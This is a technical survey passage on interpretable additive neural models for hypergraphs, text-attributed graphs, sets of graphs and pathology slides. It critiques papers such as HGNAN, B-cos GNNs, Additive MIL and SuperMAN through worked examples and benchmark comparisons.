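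### Edges that join more than two nodes

In a hypergraph, an edge, called a hyperedge, can join any number of nodes. For example, one hyperedge can represent a chemical reaction that turns two substances into three others. Ten pairwise edges would not show that all five substances take part in the same reaction. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, extend GNAN to hypergraphs with a model called HGNAN.

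HGNAN treats two hyperedges as adjacent if they share at least $s$ nodes. The distance between any two hyperedges is the number of steps needed to get from one to the other, where each step goes to an adjacent hyperedge. Suppose reactions 1 and 2 share three substances, reactions 2 and 3 share one, and reactions 1 and 3 share none. Reaction 3 is then two steps from reaction 1 for $s=1$, but unreachable from it for $s=2$. HGNAN computes a score for each value of $s$ up to a limit and averages the scores using learned weights.

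The version that makes predictions about hyperedges uses GNAN's formula, with reactions in place of nodes and a separate distance function for each $s$. Feng, Zheng and colleagues applied it to the metabolic networks of microorganisms to find reactions missing from a database. Each feature of a reaction is the net change in the number of some chemical group, such as carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen).

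In one network, the distance function was positive for the candidate reaction, negative for adjacent reactions, and slightly above zero at greater distances. An increase in carbonyl groups in an adjacent reaction therefore has the opposite effect on the score to an increase in the candidate reaction. Feng, Zheng and colleagues suggest that adjacent reactions may be competing branches of the metabolism. But all chemical groups share the distance function, so the effect of every group reverses in adjacent reactions. A simpler reading is that the model scores each reaction relative to the average of its neighbours.

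The training data also limit what such curves can show about chemistry. The false examples are real reactions in which a program replaced some substances with random ones. The curves show what separates real reactions from these false examples, and a random replacement tends to upset the balance of chemical groups in a way that no real reaction would.

For predictions about nodes, HGNAN computes a weighted sum of the feature terms of each node's neighbours instead of using a distance function. A small attention network calculates the weights from the nodes' own data. In one example, only 7 of 52 candidate neighbours had a weight above zero, and all seven belonged to the same class as the target node. The program stores the weights after training, and Feng, Zheng and colleagues argue that the model is then strictly additive.

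That is correct for the stored weights. A reader can see how much each neighbour added, but no plot shows why the attention network gave that neighbour its weight. If a feature changed and the weights were recalculated, the score could change by more than the feature's curve shows. Neural Additive Experts have the same weakness, since their gate also takes all the features as input.

The node version also loses some of a hypergraph's structure. It takes a node's neighbours from the overlap distances, which are the same for one group of three people as for three separate pairs among them, because each person is at distance 1 from the other two in both cases. Their node version loses this distinction even though Feng, Zheng and colleagues criticise methods that turn hypergraphs into ordinary graphs for losing information.

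### Nodes described by text

Ex-GraphRAG, the question-answering system of Kor Sade and colleagues, uses a form of GNAN for nodes whose features have no individual meaning. Each node in its biomedical knowledge graph has an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents a piece of text. A reader could not interpret a curve for any single number, so one network processes the whole list and GNAN's distance weights then combine the nodes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues likewise process features together in *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, where the modeller can also divide them into several groups. In both cases a reader can see how much each node contributed, but not which feature within a group was responsible.

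Ex-GraphRAG first finds the four nodes whose embeddings are most similar to the question. One version then adds only the direct neighbours of these nodes, while another follows links for up to three steps and keeps the five most relevant neighbours of each node. Both versions trim the result to a connected subgraph plus other nodes similar to the question. The GNAN-style encoder processes this subgraph, and another network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in alongside the question.

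The node scores are exact shares of the encoder's output, but the conversion network and the language model come after the encoder. The language model also receives a written description of the whole subgraph, which doesn't pass through the encoder, so a node with a score near zero can still supply the answer.

As described earlier, keeping only the 25 highest-scoring nodes made the answers worse. Kor Sade and colleagues also tried keeping the full description and marking those 25 nodes as important. The share of questions with a correct first answer rose from 28.5% to 28.9% on the smaller graphs and fell from 29.3% to 28.3% on the larger ones. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so neither change means much. The scores seem more useful for finding faults. For example, if they are high for irrelevant nodes, the problem probably lies in the retrieval or the encoder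 rather than in the language model. Nobody has yet tested whether using them this way makes faults easier to find.

### Dividing the output of a network whose nodes interact

The models above restrict how nodes combine so that each part of the model stays readable. Two recent designs let nodes interact over several rounds of message passing and still divide each score exactly among the input features. They have no curves that describe the whole model, so each explanation covers only one graph.

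Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, build their network from B-cos units. Like an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, but it shrinks the result when the inputs $x$ and the weights $w$ point in different directions:

$$\text{output} = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\; w \cdot x$$

Here $w$ has length 1 and $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. The unit is linear at $B=1$. Larger values of $B$ require closer alignment and allow interactions. Groß and colleagues use $B=2$ in most experiments.

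For a given input, the shrinking factor is a fixed number, so the unit acts like a linear one with weights $|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}w$. Adding up neighbours' values is also linear, so the whole network reduces to one table of weights that depends on the input, and the score is the sum of each feature's value times its weight. A node's contribution is the sum of these products over its features. Computing the explanation takes one forward and one backward pass.

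Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, use a division rule from game theory instead. Aumann–Shapley attribution moves all the features in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$ and credits each feature with the change in the score $f$ that it causes along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \tau(x-x')\big)\,d\tau$$

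The credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For most networks a program can only approximate the integral, a procedure known as Integrated Gradients. Feng, Yang and colleagues make it exact with PolyGIN, a network whose score is a polynomial. PolyGIN replaces ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned. Each such layer at most doubles the degree, so four layers give a polynomial of degree at most 16, with slopes of degree at most 15. Standard Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates a polynomial of degree 15 exactly from its values at eight points.

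Both designs can tell the two four-node paths apart. Suppose each node adds its neighbours' features to its own, and a B-cos unit with $B=2$ responds to X. Its outputs sum to 4.24 over the nodes of X–X–Y–Y and 3.65 over those of X–Y–X–Y. In PolyGIN, if we square the number of X nodes that each node collects and add up the squares, we get 9 for the first path and 7 for the second.

An exact total doesn't settle how to divide it, though. Take a B-cos unit with $B=2$ that has its whole weight on the first of two features, and give the features the values 3 and 4. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Here are two exact divisions of that output:

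| Method | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos weights | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Aumann–Shapley from zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |

If the second feature dropped from 4 to 0, the output would rise from 1.8 to 3. The feature therefore lowers the output, and its Aumann–Shapley credit reflects this, but its B-cos contribution is zero because it affects the output only through the shrinking factor.

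Groß and colleagues note that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, so they don't rely on exactness alone. They argue that a B-cos unit responds strongly only when its weights resemble the input, so the final weights show patterns the network has learned to recognise. This claim is about how useful the explanations are, so it needs evidence other than the algebra.

In a B-cos network, a feature with the value 0 also always contributes nothing, even if its absence is informative. For images of digits, Groß and colleagues gave each patch both its brightness and one minus its brightness, so that dark patches could contribute too. They restrict the method to classification and to networks that add up neighbours' values.

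Aumann–Shapley credits depend on a baseline that the modeller chooses. For $x_1x_2$ with $x_1=0.8$ and $x_2=0.6$, a baseline of zero gives each feature 0.24. A baseline of ½ for both features gives 0.165 to $x_1$ and 0.065 to $x_2$, the same as the Shapley values calculated earlier for features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feng, Yang and colleagues use zero in their tests. In a molecule with one yes-or-no feature per atom type, a zero baseline compares each atom with an atom of no type, which doesn't exist in chemistry.

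Neither method gives any credit to the bonds. The Aumann–Shapley path changes the atoms' features while the bonds stay fixed, and the B-cos weights multiply only features. If a ring made a molecule mutagenic regardless of which atoms it contained, both methods would still attribute that effect to the atoms' features.

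## Additive models for sets and sets of graphs

A patient's medical record can contain dozens of results from different kinds of tests, taken at irregular intervals. If the results of each kind form a small graph, the record is a set of graphs. How a model combines these graphs determines whether each one makes a separate contribution to the prediction.

### One term per member, or one for the whole set

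The Deep Sets model of Zaheer and colleagues scores a set as $r\big(\sum_i \varphi(x_i)\big)$. If $\varphi$ returns a single number and $r$ leaves the sum unchanged, each member has its own term, and removing a member subtracts exactly that term from the score.

Adding up digits is a task of this kind, because $\varphi$ only has to map each digit to its value and $r$ can be the identity. The chance of an error grows with the size of the set. The best classifiers misread about 1% of handwritten digits, so a set of 50 images had about a 40% chance of containing at least one misread digit, and Deep Sets got the total wrong about that often.

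Other tasks need a nonlinear $r$. Zaheer and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the entropy of a normal distribution from a few hundred sample points. This entropy depends on the variance, which $r$ can compute if $\varphi$ returns each value and its square. But each value's effect on the variance depends on the other values. For example, a value of 16 raises the variance a lot if the others are all near 10, but lowers it if they are scattered widely around 16.

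The exclusive-or pattern shows that some functions of a set have no additive form at all. Suppose that a set has two members, each 0 or 1, and the model should give a high score only if exactly one of them is 1. Let $\varphi(0)=a$ and $\varphi(1)=b$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold for a high score. An additive model then needs

$$a+a<\tau, \qquad a+b>\tau, \qquad b+b<\tau$$

Adding the first and last inequalities and halving gives $a+b<\tau$, which contradicts the middle one. Using $\varphi(x)=x$ and $r(s)=s(2-s)$ solves the task, since sums of 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 0. But a member with the value 1 then raises the output if the other member is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1, so only the set as a whole has a definite score.

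A set network can also combine information across members before the sum. Zaheer and colleagues describe one type of layer in which each member's new value depends on its old value and on the total over all members. *Advances in Set Function Learning* treats such layers as a standard component of set networks. With such layers, a member's term includes information from the other members even if $r$ returns its input unchanged, much as GNAN's receiver contributions include other nodes' features.

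### Tissue slides as bags of patches

The idea of giving each member of a set its own term was used in pathology before anyone applied it to sets of graphs. A digital image of a tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so programs cut it into thousands of patches. Usually only the whole slide has a label, such as "cancer". Learning from labelled sets of unlabelled members is called multiple-instance learning (MIL), and the sets are called bags.

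A common design computes a list of numbers $h_i$ for each patch and an attention weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1 over the bag. A network $p$ then turns the weighted sum into a score. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, moved the sum outside the network:

$$p\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) \quad\text{became}\quad \sum_i p(\alpha_i h_i)$$

If $p$ is linear, the two forms are the same apart from a constant. Otherwise, only the second gives each patch its own additive term in the score.

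Pathologists had often used the attention weights as a heatmap. Javed and colleagues point out that a high weight doesn't show whether a patch counts for or against a diagnosis, or which of several diagnoses it affects. For example, benign tissue that looks like cancer may get a high weight because it is evidence against cancer. In the additive model, each patch has a separate positive or negative term for each class.

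They converted three existing models and compared the AUROC before and after:

| Model | Breast cancer metastases | Lung cancer subtypes | Kidney cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the patches | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| TransMIL (a transformer) | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The additive form did little harm to performance on these tasks. The two large gains are less certain, since the table has no error bars and the metastasis test set has only 129 slides. The attention model's accuracy on that set rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, a difference of about seven slides.

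The additive heatmaps also matched a pathologist's outlines of the tumours somewhat better than attention heatmaps from the same model did (an AUPRC of 0.42 against 0.36). They helped explain the model's mistakes too. In one kidney slide, it had confused normal adrenal gland with a rare type of cancer.

Javed and colleagues claim that a patch's term is proportional to its Shapley value, which is true if the attention weights stay fixed when patches are removed. In the model, however, the weights depend on the whole bag. Suppose two patches have equal attention and values of 2 and −1, and $p$ changes nothing. Their terms are 1 and −0.5, and the score is 0.5. Without the second patch, all the attention goes to the first and the score is 2, so removing a patch whose term is −0.5 raises the score by 1.5. If an empty bag scores 0, the Shapley values are 1.75 and −1.25, which are not proportional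 to the terms.

The terms add up exactly to the score of a single bag. They don't give an exact breakdown of the prediction for a whole kidney slide, because that was a majority vote among the slide's bags, about 17 on average. The heatmaps also show each term after a sigmoid, so the displayed values don't add up to the score.

Models without additive terms need post-hoc explanations. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, note that bag models accept bags of any size, so members can be removed without inventing replacement values. But scoring a member alone and removing it from the bag can give conflicting answers. If one cancerous patch is enough for a positive result and a slide has two, each patch alone gives a positive result, but removing either one leaves the result positive. Their method therefore scores many subsets of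 the bag and fits a linear model to the results. In an additive model, the two tests differ by at most a constant.

Later work on interpretable slide models has focused more on what a patch shows than on where it is. *SI-MIL* (2023) trains a deep model together with a linear one that uses handcrafted measurements, such as statistics of the cell nuclei. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that Additive MIL's heatmaps tell users little beyond which regions matter, and that SI-MIL inherits the errors of the network that classifies the nuclei. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) discovers concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each patch with a few active units, so users don't have to define them in advance. Researchers also continue to work on attention.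 *CAR-MIL* (2026), for example, regularises it with counterfactuals.

### From test results to a score

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues extended GNAN to sets of graphs in two versions, GMAN (from *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*) and SuperMAN, which share the same architecture. SuperMAN turns each kind of test into a directed path from the earliest result to the latest, where each node is one dated measurement. The usual method puts irregularly timed results on a common time grid and fills the gaps with estimates. This can distort the data, and it discards the timing, which may be informative.

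An extended version of GNAN, called ExtGNAN, then encodes each path $G$ as a list of numbers:

$$h_G = \sum_j \sum_w \rho(\Delta_{wj})\,\psi(x_w)$$

$x_w$ holds the features of measurement $w$, and $\psi$ stands for the feature functions, each of which may process several features together. The distance function $\rho$ takes a time difference $\Delta_{wj}$ instead of a number of edges. This difference is the date of $w$ minus the date of $j$ if the path leads from $w$ to $j$, and 0 otherwise. Unlike GNAN, ExtGNAN doesn't divide by the number of nodes at each distance.

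The modeller can leave a series on its own or put it in a group with others. A series on its own adds the entries of $h_G$ directly to the score. For a group, the model applies Deep Sets to the encoded series and adds up the entries of the result:

$$r\Big(\sum_{G \in \text{group}} \varphi(h_G)\Big)$$

Every group has its own encoder, which all of its series share. The grouping determines what a reader can see:

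| Level | Series on its own | Series in a group |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | exact contribution | none |
| Whole series | exact contribution | none |
| Whole group | same as the series | exact contribution |

### A patient with three series

Suppose a model predicts Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, from three kinds of test. C-reactive protein (CRP) in the blood and calprotectin in the stool both indicate inflammation, so they form a group. Haemoglobin, which is often low in Crohn's patients, is on its own.

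The patient has two haemoglobin results six months apart. The first is normal, with a feature term of 0, and the second is low, with a term of 0.5. Let $\rho$ be 1 for a difference of zero and 0.5 for a difference of minus six months. The second result has a weight of 1 both at its own position and at the first result, where $\Delta$ is 0 because the path doesn't lead backwards. The haemoglobin series therefore adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 to the score, all from the features of the second result.

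The patient has one result for each of the other two tests, and the encoder's outputs are 1.2 for CRP and 0.8 for calprotectin. If $\varphi$ changes nothing and $r(s)=\max(0, s-1)$, the group adds 1.0. Here is how the score would change if one or both of the encoder's outputs were zero:

| CRP | Calprotectin | Group | Haemoglobin | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
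| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73.1% |

A doctor can see that haemoglobin and the inflammation group each added 1.0. But the model doesn't determine how to divide the group's 1.0 between CRP and calprotectin, because calprotectin adds 0.8 if CRP is raised and nothing if it isn't. Shapley values would give 0.6 to CRP and 0.4 to calprotectin, but only by convention.

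### A time difference of zero

GNAN can give different weights to a node itself and to a node it has no path to, but SuperMAN's definition of $\Delta$ assigns zero to both. On a forward path, every later measurement therefore counts at an earlier one as if the two were simultaneous.

This affects how much each measurement counts in total. In a series of $n$ results, the $k$-th has the structural weight

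$$k\,\rho(0) + \sum_{j>k}\rho(t_k - t_j)$$

where $t_k$ is its date. If $\rho(0)$ is 1 and the weights at longer gaps are negligible, ten yearly results have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The last result counts ten times as much as the first. It also counts ten times as much as it would if it were the patient's only result. Giving recent results more weight may be sensible, but a reader couldn't see this in a plot of $\rho$, where all the backward pairs share the single point at zero.

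It also worsens the problem with receiver contributions described earlier. In the haemoglobin example, both results have a receiver contribution of 0.5, because the normal one gets full credit for a low result from six months later.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its encoder formula uses the plain difference between the dates for every pair of measurements, even when no path connects them. Under that definition, later results have positive differences, and $\rho$ can learn separate weights for them. Anyone interpreting a SuperMAN model should check which definition the code uses.

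### What the expressivity proofs establish

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues state that SuperMAN is strictly more expressive than GNAN, and that grouping series makes it strictly more expressive than treating each series separately. A strictly more expressive model can represent every function the other model can, plus at least one more. Their proofs show only the additional function, which is exclusive-or over two features in the comparison with GNAN and exclusive-or over two members of a set in the case of grouping.

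With the definitions as written, the first part fails for GNAN. A counterexample is a graph with a single node and a graph with two unconnected nodes, where all three nodes have the same features and a feature term of $F$. In ExtGNAN, every time difference is zero, so the graphs' scores are $\rho(0)F$ and $4\rho(0)F$, which always have the same sign. GNAN can use a weight of 1 for a node itself and −2 for an unconnected node, which gives scores of $F$ and $-2F$. It can therefore put the two graphs in different classes, which ExtGNAN can't do.

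The argument does work for the version of GNAN in PyTorch Geometric, which processes features in groups but keeps GNAN's distances and its division by the number of nodes. With one feature per group, the grouped version is the same as GNAN, so exclusive-or proves that it is strictly more expressive than GNAN.

Grouping series has a different problem. Ungrouped series each have their own encoder, while grouped series share one and are then summed, so their order doesn't matter. If the features don't identify the test, a high CRP with a low calprotectin gets the same group score as a low CRP with a high calprotectin. An ungrouped model could tell them apart. Including an identifier among the features would help, and the settings that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues list for GMAN suggest that it used one. But the grouped series would still share one distance function, whereas separate series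 have one each, so grouping may prevent the model from representing some functions even though it adds others.

The SuperMAN paper states in another theorem that $\rho$ can use the table of time differences to recover which measurements are neighbours on the path. The proof shows that an algorithm can do this with the whole table, but $\rho$ takes only one difference at a time as input. If a patient has tests on days 0, 1, 2 and 4, the tests on days 2 and 4 are neighbours and those on days 0 and 2 are not. Both pairs are two days apart, so no function of the difference alone can distinguish them.

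### Results on three tasks

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested SuperMAN on two medical tasks and on fake news. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Data | Measure | SuperMAN | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of Crohn's disease | 8,567 cases, 8,567 controls | AUPRC | 83.93 ± 0.27 | 83.36 ± 0.40 |
| Intensive-care stay over 72 hours | 11,988 patients | AUPRC | 97.41 ± 0.38 | 97.00 ± 0.40 |
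| Fake news | 5,464 sharing trees | Accuracy | 97.34 ± 0.2 | 96.77 ± 0.1 |

SuperMAN came first each time, but by small margins. The margins are about 2.0, 1.3 and 4.4 standard errors, based on the variation between runs. With only three runs per model, the first two could easily be due to chance (t-test p-values of about 0.12 and 0.27). The fake-news margin is less likely to come from the random seeds (p-value of about 0.02), but the test set there is only a tenth of the data, so 0.57 percentage points is about three articles.

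About 93% of the intensive-care patients stayed longer than 72 hours, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 93, and one of the other models scored only 93.02. The two papers also disagree about what this task predicts. The GMAN paper describes the outcome for the same 11,988 patients as death in hospital, but a positive rate of 93% fits long stays rather than deaths. The GMAN paper reports an AUROC of 76.64, compared with 72.5 for the best other model.

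The Crohn's data came from Danish health registries, and the model used 17 kinds of test. Half of the people in the sample later got the disease, which makes the scores look better than they would in a screening programme. Suppose a model flags 70% of future patients and 20% of everyone else. In a balanced sample, 78% of the people it flags are future patients, compared with only 0.35% in a population where one person in 1,000 will get the disease.

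Doctors commonly measure calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease, so the existence of a result may show that a doctor already suspected it. If the records run up to shortly before the diagnosis, part of the model's success could come from detecting that suspicion.

### The price of grouping

The Crohn's score of 83.93 comes from a model with seven groups. Only platelets, haemoglobin and iron are modelled on their own. The other 14 tests share groups, so the model doesn't give exact contributions for their individual results. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also show the importance of individual measurements for one person in the Crohn's data, highlighting calprotectin and lymphocytes. Those contributions can be exact only in a model that leaves both tests ungrouped.

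They tried six arrangements of the tests, including one with no groups, and chose among them on validation data:

| Arrangement | Test AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Seven biological groups | 83.93 ± 0.27 |
| Mostly pairs | 81.50 ± 1.3 |
| No groups | 79.66 ± 0.96 |
| Standard diagnostic panels | 79.06 ± 3.4 |
| Groups derived from the data | 79.04 ± 7.8 |
| Broad categories | 75.21 ± 2.3 |

The fully readable model, with no groups, scored 4.27 points below the best one, and below four of the eight other models in the comparison. The choice of groups changed the score by almost nine points, about 15 times SuperMAN's margin over the best competitor. Three of the five groupings scored lower than no grouping. Overfitting or the shared encoders could explain this.

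The appendix describes the groups for the intensive-care task in two incompatible ways. In one version, 29 of the 36 signals each form their own group. In the other, nine groups cover all 36 signals, and no single measurement has an exact contribution.

The fake-news model is hard to interpret for a different reason. Most of a node's features are embeddings of text that its user wrote. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues split each sharing tree into paths, and as with Ex-GraphRAG, a reader can see how much a user on an ungrouped path contributed, but not why. Where paths overlap, a user's contribution is also summed over several copies of the same node.

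### What the ablations tested

An ablation removes one part of a model to see how much worse it predicts. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retrained their best Crohn's model with five such changes:

| Change | Drop in AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Average the series in a group instead of using Deep Sets | 19.98 ± 0.28 |
| Skip the encoder | 17.70 ± 0.15 |
| Encode each measurement with an ordinary network | 15.00 ± 2.09 |
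| Give every time difference the same weight | 12.39 ± 1.39 |
| Use plain GNAN, with one function per feature | 4.38 ± 2.85 |

This model clearly relies on the timing of the tests. The benefit of processing features together is less certain, because the drop in performance without it varied widely between runs.

Removing the groups altogether also prevents series from interacting, but it lowered performance by only 4.27 points, so lost interactions alone don't explain the largest drop, which came from averaging within groups. Averaging probably does worse because it keeps the disadvantage of a shared encoder without the nonlinear step that could make up for it. For example, all six kinds of white-cell count would pass through the same functions and become indistinguishable once averaged.

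Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also report that SuperMAN had the lowest calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They give its error as 0.028 and the errors of four of the other models as between 2.16 and 3.32. Those four figures are probably percentages, because a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. If SuperMAN's figure is a fraction, it equals 2.8%, and two of the four models were better calibrated, with errors of 2.16% and 2.40%.

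## What the additive restriction costs in accuracy

Restricting what a model can express reduces accuracy only if the outcome depends on something the model leaves out. For tabular data, the loss is small in recent studies, at least for models with pairwise terms. For graphs, published results conflict, partly because some researchers have trained the same models much more successfully than others.

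### Tables of data

In the broadest test so far, from November 2026, Dimitriadis and colleagues ran their spline-based GA2M on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tables that includes results for about 30 other models. The GA2M ranked 11th of 29 on regression and 7th of 32 on both binary and multiclass classification. The models ahead of it had been extensively tuned, while the GA2M ran with fixed settings, so its rank may understate how accurate it can be.

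This result, though, is for pairwise models, not NAMs. Because this GA2M includes all pairs, a table with 20 features needs 190 heatmaps. Dimitriadis and colleagues say a version with only single-feature terms did worse, but they give no figures. They also cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues in which seven additive models were competitive with five black-box models on 20 datasets.

A model with a good average rank can still be much less accurate than other models on particular datasets. One of the TALENT tables, kin8nm, describes a simulated robot arm with eight joints, whose hand position depends on all the joint angles together. The GA2M explained 61% of the variance in the outcome, while LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, explained 82%.

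Unrestricted models are also getting better. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance and can then predict on a new one without tuning. On an ancestry dataset in *Beyond IID* (2026), two of them had an error score of about 1.37, compared with 1.53 for the best tuned tree model. The comparison didn't include a GA2M, so it's unclear how far behind these newer models one would be.

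### Predictions where training data are missing

A restricted model may predict unfamiliar cases better, because each term needs data on only one or two features. The training data might not include an 84-year-old with a high fever, but they probably include 84-year-olds and patients with high fevers.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this on regression tables. For each table, they used a search program to look for a compact region inside the data that was hard to predict from the rest. They trained the GA2M and LightGBM on the data outside the region, tested them inside it, and measured how far $R^2$ fell compared with an ordinary test. ($R^2$ is the share of variance explained. It is negative if a model does worse than always predicting the average.) The GA2M's $R^2$ fell less on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.49, and its median advantage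 was 0.12.

The choice of datasets makes the GA2M look better than it should. Its largest advantage, 2.12, came from a table of laptop prices on which both models had a negative $R^2$ in the held-out region. The study's rules should have excluded this dataset, and without it the average advantage is 0.16. The rules did remove 13 other datasets where both models failed, including two about computer activity on which the GA2M's $R^2$ fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. A tree model's predictions tend to stay near the outcomes in its training data, whereas a spline surface can take extreme values where there are no data to constrain it. The GA2M usually lost less accuracy than LightGBM, but its largest losses were much larger.

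### Two comparisons of GNAN that disagree

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six black-box graph networks on 13 tasks. GNAN was best or second best on nine, and they concluded that a model can be intelligible without losing much accuracy. In October 2026, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared GNAN with three black-box networks on ten datasets and found that it performed far worse on most.

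The first group measured classification by accuracy and the second by AUROC, but a rough conversion is possible. If the two classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below uses this formula.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (2024 paper) | AUROC (2026 paper) | Accuracy implied by AUROC |
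|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | GNAN | 73.2% | 0.821 | 74% |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 73.3% | 0.811 | 73% |
| Mutagenicity | GNAN | 72.2% | 0.751 | 68% |
| Mutagenicity | GIN | 69.4% | 0.868 | 79% |
| NCI1 | GNAN | 76.9% | 0.651 | 61% |
| NCI1 | GIN | 80.0% | 0.868 | 79% |

The two papers' results agree on PROTEINS. GNAN came first in the 2026 paper, but its lead over GIN was about the size of the variation between runs.

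On Mutagenicity, the papers disagree mostly about GIN's accuracy. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings for GNAN but only eight for each baseline, while Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tried 30 for each. Reddy and colleagues got 75.7% from GCN, a simple message-passing network, which is higher than any model's accuracy in the 2024 paper. GNAN's second place on this dataset is therefore probably due in large part to weak baselines.

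On NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds tested for activity against tumours, the 2024 and 2026 papers report similar results for GIN but not for GNAN. The data splits differ (ten-fold cross-validation in 2024, five random splits in 2026), but that didn't hurt GIN, so training is a likelier cause. The 2026 GNANs had two or three layers and at most 500 passes through the data, whereas the original ones had three or five layers and up to 1,000 passes. The 2026 GNAN also did barely better than a version of AMIGA that uses only atom types (an AUROC of 0.642), so it had learned almost nothing from the structure of the molecules. The original GNAN had learned something from structure, since its accuracy was seven points above the 69.8% that Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, give for a baseline that ignores structure under the same cross-validation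 scheme. Running the original code on the new splits would show whether training is the whole explanation.

### The QM9 results

The results conflict most on QM9. One target is polarizability ($\alpha$), which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report an error of 4.28 for GNAN and 4.67 for GIN, while Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues report 2.66 and 0.44. GNAN's error is about 0.9 times GIN's in the first paper and about six times GIN's in the second. Different units can't explain this, because changing the unit doesn't change the ratio.

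The GNAN paper's GIN figures for the three QM9 targets (4.67, 2.60 and 1.42) almost match those that Brockschmidt (2019), in *GNN-FiLM*, reported for a related network that also receives the type of each bond (4.67, 2.64 and 1.42). These figures are probably errors divided by chemical accuracy, the ratio Gilmer and colleagues used. For polarizability, chemical accuracy is 0.1 cubic bohr, so 4.67 would mean a raw error of 0.47, close to the 0.44 in the 2026 paper. For the other two targets, the converted errors are about half of the 2026 ones. If the baseline figures came from earlier work, GNAN may have had different splits, inputs or even units from the baselines. The GNAN paper doesn't describe its procedure for QM9, so the near match remains unexplained.

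Even at face value, the QM9 results are weak evidence for GNAN. Its leads over the next-best model were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, no larger than the spread between runs. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues attribute these leads to GNAN's direct connections between distant atoms. But Alon and Yahav had already tried a simple change to message passing, in which every atom exchanges messages with every other in the last round. This change lowered the error on $\alpha$ from 4.67 to 2.28, well below GNAN's 4.28, and the changed network matched or beat GNAN on the other two targets.

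GIN is a modest baseline here. *Flexible dual-branched message passing neural network for quantum mechanical property prediction* (2021) reports raw errors of about 0.044 on $\alpha$, a tenth of GIN's, for networks that also use the atoms' positions in space.

### What G-NAMRFF and AMIGA gain

The best black-box network beat G-NAMRFF on all six of Reddy and colleagues' node datasets, by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points, although they write that G-NAMRFF matches or exceeds the best black-box networks on all six. G-NAMRFF led on two of their five graph datasets, MUTAG and PTC, both of which are small. About two-thirds of the 188 molecules in MUTAG belong to one class, and the black-box networks scored between 64% and 68% on it, so they had learned almost nothing. On NCI1, every model in the comparison scored below the 69.8% of the baseline that ignores graph structure.

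G-NAMRFF also beat GNAN on all ten datasets where both could run. But the GNAN in this comparison scored 50.9% on NCI1 and 59.6% on PROTEINS, about what a model gets by always predicting the larger class, so its training had evidently failed. On Cornell, a small network of web pages, GNAN scored 71.8%, compared with 85.7% in the original GNAN paper, even though four baseline scores match that paper's to the first decimal.

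The results of Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues are the only ones that put all three additive models on the same splits with the same amount of tuning:

| Dataset | GIN | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | | |
| Mutagenicity | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| PTC | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.574 |
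| **Mean absolute error (lower is better)** | | | | |
| QM9, $\alpha$ | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 3.35 |
| QM9, HOMO energy | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| QM9, dipole moment | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
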